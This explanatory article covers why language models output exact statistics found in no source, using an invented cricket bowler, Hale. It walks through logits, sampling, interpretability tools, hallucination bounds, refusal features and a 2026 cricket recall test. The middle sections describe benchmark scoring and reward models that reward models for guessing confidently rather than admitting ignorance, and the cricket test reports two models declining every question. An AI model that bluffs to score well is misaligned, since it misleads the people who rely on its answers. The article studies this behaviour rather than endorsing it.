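# Why a language model can state an exact statistic that appears in no source it was trained on

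## What a language model does when it is asked for a number

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a factual question with an exact figure that appears in none of their training documents. For example, a cricket fan might ask, "How many first-class wickets did Hale take for Northshire?" and get the answer "129".

In cricket, a bowler takes a wicket by getting a batter out. Record books keep separate totals for first-class matches, which last three days or more, and for one-day matches. In this invented example, a bowler named Hale took 87 first-class wickets for the county of Northshire and another 42 in one-day matches. His team-mates Cole and Marsh took 124 and 139 first-class wickets. All four figures appear in the model's training data, the text it learned from, but no document in that data gives 129, the sum of Hale's two totals,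 as anyone's wicket total.

The right answer is 87, but the model's answer of 129 does not look random. It is the sum of Hale's two totals. It is also close to 131.5, the midpoint between Cole and Marsh, and it matches the first two digits of Cole's 124 followed by the last digit of Marsh's 139. We can't tell from the number alone which of these ways the model arrived at it, or whether it used any of them.

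An *unsourced figure* is a specific number that no training document states for the thing asked about. A *partial fact* is a stored association that is relevant to the question but does not answer it, such as Hale's one-day total or Cole's 124. *Blending* means combining several partial facts into one output by adding up evidence, estimating a size, summing or recombining digits.

### From the question to a sampled token

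*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. A model answers questions because answers are probable continuations of questions. Its training text contains many questions followed by answers, and developers then train it further on hundreds of thousands of examples of questions and instructions with suitable responses.

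"Word" is a simplification, because the program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model examined layer by layer in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common English words mostly take one token each, while a rare name such as "Northshire" would probably take two or more. A number may be one token or several, depending on the model. For simplicity, we will treat 129 as one for now.

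Each token selects a row from a large table of numbers called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2), and it is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. The term comes from the description of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream is a running sum of vectors and does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A model may have 12 layers, or 96 or more, and each layer contains two kinds of component.

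*Attention heads* copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The head computes the $a_{ij}$ afresh for each text, from how well the current position matches each earlier one. At the end of the question, where the answer has to come out, one head might draw mostly on the position of "Hale" and another on "wickets".

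*MLP layers* (also called feed-forward layers) transform the vector at one position without looking at the others, and they hold much of what the model recalls. Their output is again a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u$$

Here $n_u(x)$ measures how strongly the input matches the $u$-th learned pattern, and $w_u$ is the vector that the layer adds when the input matches. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that earlier researchers compared this to a key-value memory, in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value. In a simplified example, a pattern that responds to Hale's name adds a vector that favours cricket terms, or the number 87. In practice, most of the individual units in these layers respond to several apparently unrelated inputs. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out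 of most of their 2021 analysis because they had had "much less success" in understanding them.

After the last layer the program multiplies the final vector, $x_{\text{final}}$, by one more table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, one per token, and these scores are the *logits*:

$$z = x_{\text{final}} W_U$$

The final vector is a sum, so each logit is a sum too. (Most models rescale the vector before computing the logits, but this matters little here.) The logit for "129" adds up the contributions of the embedding, every attention head and every MLP layer, and it can be high even when no single contribution amounts to a memory of "129".

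Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented scores, that only five tokens were in the running after the question about Hale:

| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.38 |
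| 124 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.23 |
| 87 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.19 |
| 139 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 42 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.05 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to every score in the table would not change the probabilities, and a lead of 0.5 makes 129 about 1.65 times as likely as 124, whatever the other scores are.

The probabilities always sum to one. A database query for Hale's record can return nothing, but softmax always distributes the full probability among the possible tokens, even when the evidence for every number is weak. The model can answer "I don't know" only by generating it as a string of tokens, whose probabilities are calculated in the same way as those of the numbers. That answer often ends up less probable than a number because of how developers train and test these systems.

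The program then chooses a token. In *sampling*, it draws a random number and picks a token according to its probability. With the table above, a draw of 0.2 gives 129 and a draw of 0.5 gives 124. If a hundred people asked the question, about 38 would read that Hale took 129 wickets, 23 would get Cole's total, and 19 would get the right answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so all hundred would get 129. Someone who sees a single reply of 129 therefore can't tell whether it was the model's most probable token or a less probable one that happened to be drawn.

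The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is the most probable first token of the answer, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable second. Similarly, once 129 is in the text, the tokens that follow, perhaps "wickets" and then a remark about Hale's career, depend on it, and the computation does not mark it as a guess. If the model writes a number in several tokens, the later digits also depend on the earlier ones.

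### Why there is no list of documents to look up

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The *weights* are the entries of its matrices: the embedding table, $W_{OV}$, the patterns and vectors of the MLP layers, and $W_U$. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the values the model computes from a particular text, such as the residual stream, the $a_{ij}$ and the logits. When someone asks about Hale, whatever the model has retained about him from training is in the weights, and it can affect the answer only through the activations.

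A language model is trained by predicting the next token of its training text, and its weights are adjusted slightly each time to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens for each weight. A yearbook entry that gives Hale 87 first-class wickets makes small changes to a great many weights, and text about Cole, other counties and bowling in general changes many of the same ones. The entry is not stored separately under Hale's name, and the model does not need a record of which document caused which change to predict text.

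A model can recite some passages word for word, but it still generates them one token at a time by the procedure above. The program never opens a document during this procedure or checks whether one exists. It produces a correct 87 and an incorrect 129 by the same kind of calculation.

The Hale example assumes that the model answers from its weights alone and gives the number without writing out any working. If a chatbot has a search tool, the pages it retrieves become part of the prompt. Attention heads can then copy a figure from those pages, and a reader can check the answer against them.

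### Tools for looking at the activations

Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect every activation, but the activations are hard to interpret because too many units add to the residual stream for each to have its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the units that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. Researchers use several tools to interpret the stream.

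The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to show what the model would output if it skipped its remaining layers. Nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 with a passage that described a "model with 175 billion parameters". After "175", the middle layers predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma. As nostalgebraist warned at the time, the method shows only part of what the activations contain. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gives no plausible predictions on some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a version with a learned correction for each layer.

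*Direct logit attribution* splits a logit, which is a sum, into the amounts that individual components add or subtract. To find how much one head or MLP layer contributes to the logit of 129, it multiplies that component's output by the column of $W_U$ for 129. Subtracting the corresponding amount for 124 shows which number's logit the component raises relative to the other's. The result leaves out the component's indirect effects, which come from changing the input of later layers.

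In an *activation patching* experiment, a researcher runs the model on the question about Hale and again on the same question about Cole, copies one internal value from the Cole run into the Hale run, and checks whether the output changes. If the answer moves towards 124, it depends on something that value carried. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, later components sometimes compensate for the change.

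A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a player's birth year or the rough size of his wicket total, from the language model's activations. If the probe works on players who were not in its own training set, the activations contain that information. This result is only a correlation, so it does not show that the language model uses the information. A powerful probe may also have learned to compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations.

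Patching can test what the other three methods suggest. If the logit lens shows 129 in the middle of the model, or a probe finds a total "somewhat above 100" there, a researcher can alter that part of the activations and see whether the final number changes accordingly. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer in which the user can read any cell of the residual stream through a lens and then edit it to test the reading.

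### What "matches no source" can mean

It helps to know what kind of figure you have before using these tools to check it. A checker who searches for Hale's 129 and finds nothing can report that it matches no source, but that would be true in several quite different situations.

In this example, 129 looks like a false blend. The training data contained the answer to the question about first-class wickets, but the model produced a number that fits its other partial facts about Hale and his team-mates better than it fits the truth.

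If the cricket follower had asked how many wickets Hale took for Northshire in first-class and one-day matches together, 129 would have been correct. It is the sum of two published figures, although nobody ever printed the total. A figure that appears in no source can therefore be true, and a checker who treats "not found" as "false" will mark correct arithmetic as an error.

The figure may also be true of someone else. Suppose, contrary to the record, that another bowler named Hale had taken exactly 129 first-class wickets for a different county. The training data would then contain the number as that bowler's total. It would still be an unsourced figure for Northshire's Hale, but the model would not have produced it by blending totals.

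The last possibility is that the checker missed a source. It could be a scanned yearbook that the search engine never indexed, a web page that has since disappeared, a table with Hale's name at the top and the total forty rows below, or a sentence with the number written out in words. The source might also contain a misprint. In any of these cases, the model repeated a figure that was in its training data.

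These situations have different explanations. If the number is a false blend, we need to explain how several partial facts produced it. If it is a correct total, we need to find out whether the model added 87 and 42 or reached the sum some other way, and proof that it can add in general would not show that it did so here. If the figure belongs to a namesake, we need to explain why Hale's name led to another man's record. If a source was missed, ordinary recall is enough to explain the number, and the sensible response is a better search. The Hale example rules out the missed source and the namesake because it stipulates what every document contains. Someone checking a real cricketer's record doesn't start with that knowledge.

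## Why a model gives an exact figure it has not securely learned

The training data includes Hale's total of 87 first-class wickets, so a model could in principle learn the figure. But it will learn the form of the sentence much sooner, because many documents about bowlers contain phrases like "took 112 wickets for the county". From these, the model learns that a whole number belongs between "took" and "wickets" and roughly how large that number tends to be. It can learn that Hale's number is 87 only from the few documents that state his total.

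A rough calculation shows how much a model gains from learning the phrase alone. Training lowers the loss, which at each token is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ where the number goes. If it learned only that a number from 1 to 200 belongs there, and gave each the same probability, the loss would fall to $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. About half of the possible improvement therefore comes from general knowledge of cricket writing, which every document about a bowler reinforces. To get the rest, the model has to learn each bowler's figure separately.

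In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this order of learning in small models that they trained from scratch. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and generated biographies from sentence templates. They then measured how well a model predicted each attribute in sentences worded differently from those it had been trained on for that person, so that reciting a memorised sentence would not count as knowledge.

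Very early in training, the models learned which values each attribute takes and how often. They then performed as well as an ideal model that had those frequencies but no information about any individual. Their performance stayed flat for a period roughly proportional to the number of people in the data, and they began to connect particular people with particular values only afterwards. At first, when a model had to produce a birth date, its attention heads drew mostly on the words that showed a birth date was due and little on the person's name. The weight on the name grew during the flat period. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed through this period, the new model learned without the delay.

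A commercial chatbot has learned facts about a great many people, but for an obscure player it may have learned little more than the general spread of totals. Learning about other people doesn't necessarily make it more cautious about him. As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. Those models had only about 44 million weights, and no fact in their data could help them infer another. When asked about Hale, a commercial model can use related facts, such as his one-day total and his team-mates' records, so its guess may be narrower than the general spread, though not necessarily closer to the truth.

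The same behaviour is easy to produce in a much larger model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format. The model continued with "Pickleball" and an explanation of the game. It had no usable information about a Michael Batkin, but a sentence that begins this way nearly always continues with the name of a sport.

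### How many errors a calibrated model must make

Some errors of this kind would remain even if a model learned everything in its training data perfectly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) sets a lower limit on how often they occur. The result covers *arbitrary facts*, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch. A bowler's wicket total is nearly arbitrary, since the length of his career narrows the range but doesn't settle the number. The result applies to *base models*, which have only been through *pretraining*, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text.

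It also assumes that the model is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear equally often, on average, in natural text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that makes a group of statements too probable can lower its loss by scaling their probabilities down.

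The *singleton rate* is the share of statements of a given kind of fact in the training data whose fact appears only once. Suppose the data contained ten sentences about wicket totals. Five state Cole's total, three state Marsh's, and two state the totals of two lesser-known bowlers, one each. Two of the ten sentences state a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20 percent.

This rate is an estimate of how much is missing from the data. If you took out one of the ten sentences at random and looked for its fact among the other nine, you would fail to find it two times in ten. So about a fifth of new sentences on the subject should state facts that the data does not contain. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

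A calibrated model has to reproduce this pattern, so about a fifth of its sentences about wicket totals will state something that is not in its data. But the data doesn't show which of these new statements are true. If 200 totals are plausible for a bowler, only about one in 200 of these statements will be right by luck, so the error rate will be close to the singleton rate.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training data:

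$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the singleton rate and $n$ is the number of training documents. The proof applies to a model that generates text without a prompt. It assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that all these facts are true. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the candidate facts missing from the data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

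The third term matters for numbers. Kalai and Vempala were considering statements with many variable parts (who ate what, where, when and why), for which possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. But with 200 plausible wicket totals, there are only 199 falsehoods for each fact, so the term is about 1.5 and the bound gives no information.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works better here. It covers questions and answers, and it allows "I don't know" as an answer in the training data. Again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

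$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where err is the probability of a wrong answer, $sr$ is the singleton rate (leaving out answers of "I don't know"), $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the training data held 100 million questions and answers about players' records, that each question had 199 possible wrong answers, and that 20 million of the questions appeared just once with an answer. Then $sr$ is 0.20, the second term is 0.010 and the third is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would answer wrongly at least 17.5 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about $sr$, so the true minimum lies between 17.5 and about 20 percent. With only a million examples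 and the same $sr$, the third term would grow to 0.118, and the guaranteed minimum would drop to about 7 percent.

In the proof, the unavoidable errors are about facts missing from the training data, and the singletons only serve to estimate how many of those there are. A model with a perfect memory could answer correctly about every player who appeared once in its training data, including Hale, so the theorem doesn't make an error about his 87 unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala say that there is no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as sums, and they suggest that limited model capacity may explain errors on the repeated facts. Limited capacity could also explain an error on a fact like Hale's, which appeared in perhaps one yearbook among trillions of tokens.

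*Innovation* (2026) splits the argument into two steps. First, a model *innovates* if it gives some probability to statements absent from its training data, and a calibrated model always innovates if any true statement is missing from that data. Second, under conditions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, a fixed fraction of the probability on these new statements very probably falls on false ones. The second step doesn't require calibration, so it also applies to models that have lost their calibration in later training but still produce new statements.

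### Scoring rules that reward a guess

These proofs don't rule out a system that declines whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Developers also do a lot of *post-training*, the later stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, partly to reduce false statements. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained version less so.

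Chatbots still guess, sometimes even against instructions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (His birthday is in the autumn.)

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on *benchmarks*, the standard tests by which developers compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess at a wicket total has a 30 percent chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of success. Of two models that have learned the same facts, the one that always guesses will therefore outscore the one that answers "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues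 looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still lead to a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with a false detail.

Their remedy is to print a *confidence target* $t$ in the instructions and take off $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

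$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point and the 30 percent guess loses 0.4 points on average. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two by mistake) and the guess loses 1.8. Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to the main benchmarks, since one more specialised test for hallucination would do little to change which models top the leaderboards.

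The algebra is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues surveyed scoring rules but did not train the same model under two different rules to see whether its behaviour changed. Some developers already train against the incentive to guess. Google's report on its Gemma 2 models, for example, states that adding training examples that encourage refusals improved their factuality scores.

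Other researchers accept the argument and look for other things that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models, which developers train on people's choices between answers and then use to score a chatbot's output during post-training. These people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. If that is right, changing the leaderboards' rules would not remove all of the reward for guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats human preferences as a separate explanation, alongside the scoring argument.

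Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with every computable "ground truth" on all inputs, and some people have taken this to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion, and the dispute is largely about definitions. If a hallucination is any mismatch with the correct answer, "I don't know" counts as one whenever an answer exists, but if it is a plausible falsehood, a system can avoid it by declining to answer. The second definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe "129 wickets".

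Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds no clear answer.

### How a familiar name can set off an answer

Post-training teaches models to decline some questions, and Lindsey and colleagues traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They looked for *features*, patterns in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and used attribution graphs to map which features influenced which others. In its normal chat format, the model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. A group of features connected with sport made it more likely to name one, but a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" had a stronger effect.

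The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default. Features that respond to almost any chat-formatted question switch them on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to activate whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

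They tested this account by changing the model's activations. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random (chess was one). When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many of the changes worked only when they were much larger than the features' normal activity. The features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

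In the case most relevant to Hale, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that question too. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining, even though it could not correctly name one of his papers.

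Something similar could happen with Hale. His name might appear in dozens of match reports and team lists, but his career total in only one yearbook. If the name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, the model will produce a number, and its stored association with 87 may be too weak for it to choose 87 over other numbers. The model would be more likely to decline to answer about a bowler whose name appeared nowhere, so a moderately well-known player can be a riskier subject than an unknown one.

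Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found signals of this kind in two Gemma 2 models from Google and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every answer wrong. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break the residual stream into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for directions that differed in activity between known and unknown items at the last token of the name. The directions that best separated the two groups did so for all four kinds of item. One was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

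These directions also affected whether the models answered. On 100 questions about unknown items, adding the "unknown" direction to the residual stream of the smaller Gemma model made it decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and the researchers had to add vectors about twice the size of the residual stream.

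Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The signal also affects what the model retrieves. Attention heads that copy facts from a name's position to the end of the question gave more weight to known names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced that weight even for famous names. So a familiar name may both remove the barrier to answering and increase how much stored material about that name reaches the answer, whether or not the material includes the fact in question.

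Later work separates recognising a name from knowing the facts even more sharply. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Measures of how concentrated the model's activations were, taken before it began its answer, distinguished famous names from invented ones. Given one famous and one invented name chosen at random, these measures ranked the two correctly at least 94 percent of the time, even in the smallest model.

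The answers were much worse. Under a strict judge, the four models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers for about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a more lenient judge, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. A typical mistake in the smaller models was to identify the athlete correctly and then add a false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who never won one. Telling right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes was also much harder than spotting the invented names, and no measure of the activations did it consistently.

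The Bielik models hardly ever declined to answer. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers, two-thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes. A name's unfamiliarity was clearly detectable in the models' activations but had almost no effect on what they wrote. The prompt may have contributed, since it was a request for one sentence on who the person was, with no mention that the model could decline. The study is a single-author preprint, and the strict judge marked down some answers only because they had been cut off at 64 tokens.

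How often a model declines therefore depends on its developer as well as on the name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested several models on names of varying fame. Models often refused for little-known people and almost never for universally known ones, but some wrote a confident biography for every name. Refusal can also be fragile. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations could suppress abstention as easily as induce it. It also warns that a system that declined based on unfamiliarity alone would give fewer answers about obscure people, including fewer correct ones.

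### A cricket test of models from 2026

In July 2026, a blogger who signs as ssp tested current models on cricket statistics for *Can Frontier Models Recall Long-Tail Facts?* (2026). ssp chose 110 international matches in T20, the shortest common form of the game, from the public database Cricsheet. None involved a leading national side. Each question gave the teams, date and ground and asked for one fact about the match. The test had ten questions for each of eleven types of fact, such as who won the toss, how many runs a team scored, or how many wickets the best bowler took.

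Each model received every question twice, without web access. The first time, the instructions told it not to guess and let it return no answer. The second time, it had to give its best answer, and the answer form had no option to decline.

| Model | Right, free to decline | Wrong, free to decline | Declined | Right, forced | Wrong, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 22 | 72 | 30 | 80 |
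| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | 19 | 76 | 32 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 2 | 93 | 40 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 27 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 26 | 84 |

When they were free to decline, the three GPT-5.6 models got almost the same number of answers right, but Luna gave eleven times as many wrong answers as Sol. Sol was evidently much better at recognizing when it had learned a fact. Forcing Sol to answer added 25 correct answers and 68 wrong ones. The two Claude models declined everything, so they gave no wrong answers but also withheld any facts they had learned.

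The two Claude models got 26 and 27 of the 110 questions right when they were required to answer, but they may not have known much. Thirty of the questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about fifteen of them right. Always giving a typical number of wickets for the best bowler would probably add a few more, which leaves only a small margin over guessing. On the thirty questions that asked for a team's total, the top scorer's runs or the runs in the whole match, neither model got any right. Each gave thirty exact figures because the form required a number.

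The refusals also complicate the account of familiar names, because the Claude models declined even though every question named two national teams and most of the countries must have been familiar to them. Post-training may by now have trained them to distinguish a known country from a known match, or the instruction not to guess may have been enough. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, or what either model would do if a fan asked about Hale in an ordinary chat.

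Its figures are also rough because this is a small test on an independent blog, and ssp ran each condition only once, at a low reasoning-effort setting. Ten questions of each type are too few to compare types reliably. The questions and code are public, so others can repeat the test. An earlier test on the same site, corvi.careers' *Measuring LLM Hallucinations in Stats-Rich Domains (Cricket T20)* (2025), used a different set of 100 questions. GPT-5 answered 35 of them and got 27 right. The two sets differ too much for the scores to show whether models improved in between.

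Luna's answers matched Cricsheet on 98 of the 110 questions when ssp required it to search the web, and on 30 when it had to answer from memory. One answer from the web searches gave Bulgaria's score as 119 when Cricsheet had 125, because Luna had taken the figure from a match Bulgaria played earlier that day. ssp suggests that models answering from memory blend a weak trace of the right scorecard with common patterns. The scoring recorded only whether each answer matched Cricsheet, so it can't show whether the wrong numbers arose this way.

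## How several partial facts add up to one answer

Each logit is a sum, so a number with some support from several sources can have a higher logit than a number with strong support from only one. The kind of blending that ssp suggested therefore needs no special mechanism. Researchers have traced this process closely for questions with short verbal answers, such as which country a monument is in or which sport an athlete plays.

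### How a fact reaches the answer position

The usual account of factual recall, which Geva and colleagues published in 2023, has three steps. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model first *enriches* the name. In its early layers, it adds vectors at the last token of "Colosseum" for many things associated with the building, such as Rome, Italy and ruins. Enrichment can't depend on what the prompt asks for, because a position can draw only on earlier positions and "country" comes after the name in this prompt. Second, attention heads copy information about the *relation* (the kind of fact wanted, here a country) to the last position. Third, heads in later layers copy facts from the name to that position.

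In the GPT-style models that researchers studied first, most of the enriching happens in early MLP layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared several model families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that in Qwen-based models, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP layers do.

The relation takes effect at the last position many layers before the name does. Agarwal (2026) showed this in *Relation Before Entity*, using activation patching in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. One prompt asked for the capital of France and another for the language of Japan. Agarwal copied the vector at the last position of the Japan prompt into the France prompt, one layer at a time. Copies from the middle layers tended to produce "French", which combines the relation from the Japan prompt with the country from the France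 prompt. Copies from late layers tended to produce "Japanese". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation first carried over in more than 40 percent of cases at layer 10, and the country first did so at layer 20. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers.

The model already had the information about the country, but it hadn't yet reached the last position. When Agarwal copied the vector at the country's own position instead, the answer changed in 90 to 100 percent of cases in the early and middle layers. If recall works in the same order for Hale, the model is already set to produce a wicket total by the time the facts about Hale reach the last position.

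### Four kinds of contribution

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) proposed that these facts add up. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on 106 prompts covering ten relations. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens, and it was usually the most probable.

Their main tool was a finer version of direct logit attribution, which splits a head's contribution to a logit by the positions it draws on. In the notation used earlier, and with $u_t$ for the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, the head adds

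$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{name}} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\,u_t \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{relation}} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\,u_t$$

to the logit of $t$, apart from rescaling and a contribution from the word "Fact:" at the start of each prompt. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a *subject head* if the part from the name was, on average, more than ten times the part from the relation. A *relation head* has the opposite ratio, and *mixed heads* are everything in between. They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

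Subject heads copy facts about the name, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still significantly raised the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". They found a handful of heads that gave the name more weight when the prompt asked for a matching kind of fact, but all of them dealt with countries. In the Hale example, a misfiring head could raise the logit of 42, his one-day total, when the question is about first-class wickets.

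Relation heads, by contrast, respond to a phrase like "plays the sport of" by raising the scores of many sports at once, and roughly the same sports for every athlete. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average. MLP layers at the last position also raised the scores of a wide range of sports or countries without favouring the right one.

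Mixed heads do both jobs, and one of them shows how the parts add up. For Michael Jordan's sport, the part from the relation gave "games" 1.08 and "basketball" 1.03. The part from his name added 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games". The totals were 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the right answer ranked first even though the larger part had ranked it second.

The model's less probable answers show traces of both kinds of evidence. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, its most probable token was "France", followed by "Belgium" and "Paris". "France" gets support both for being a country and for its link to the tower, whereas "Belgium" gets only the first kind and "Paris" only the second.

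Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These shares leave out several components that pushed the logit down. Chughtai and colleagues also removed the direct contribution of each group in turn, and the loss rose every time, by 11 to 714 percent depending on the group and the relation.

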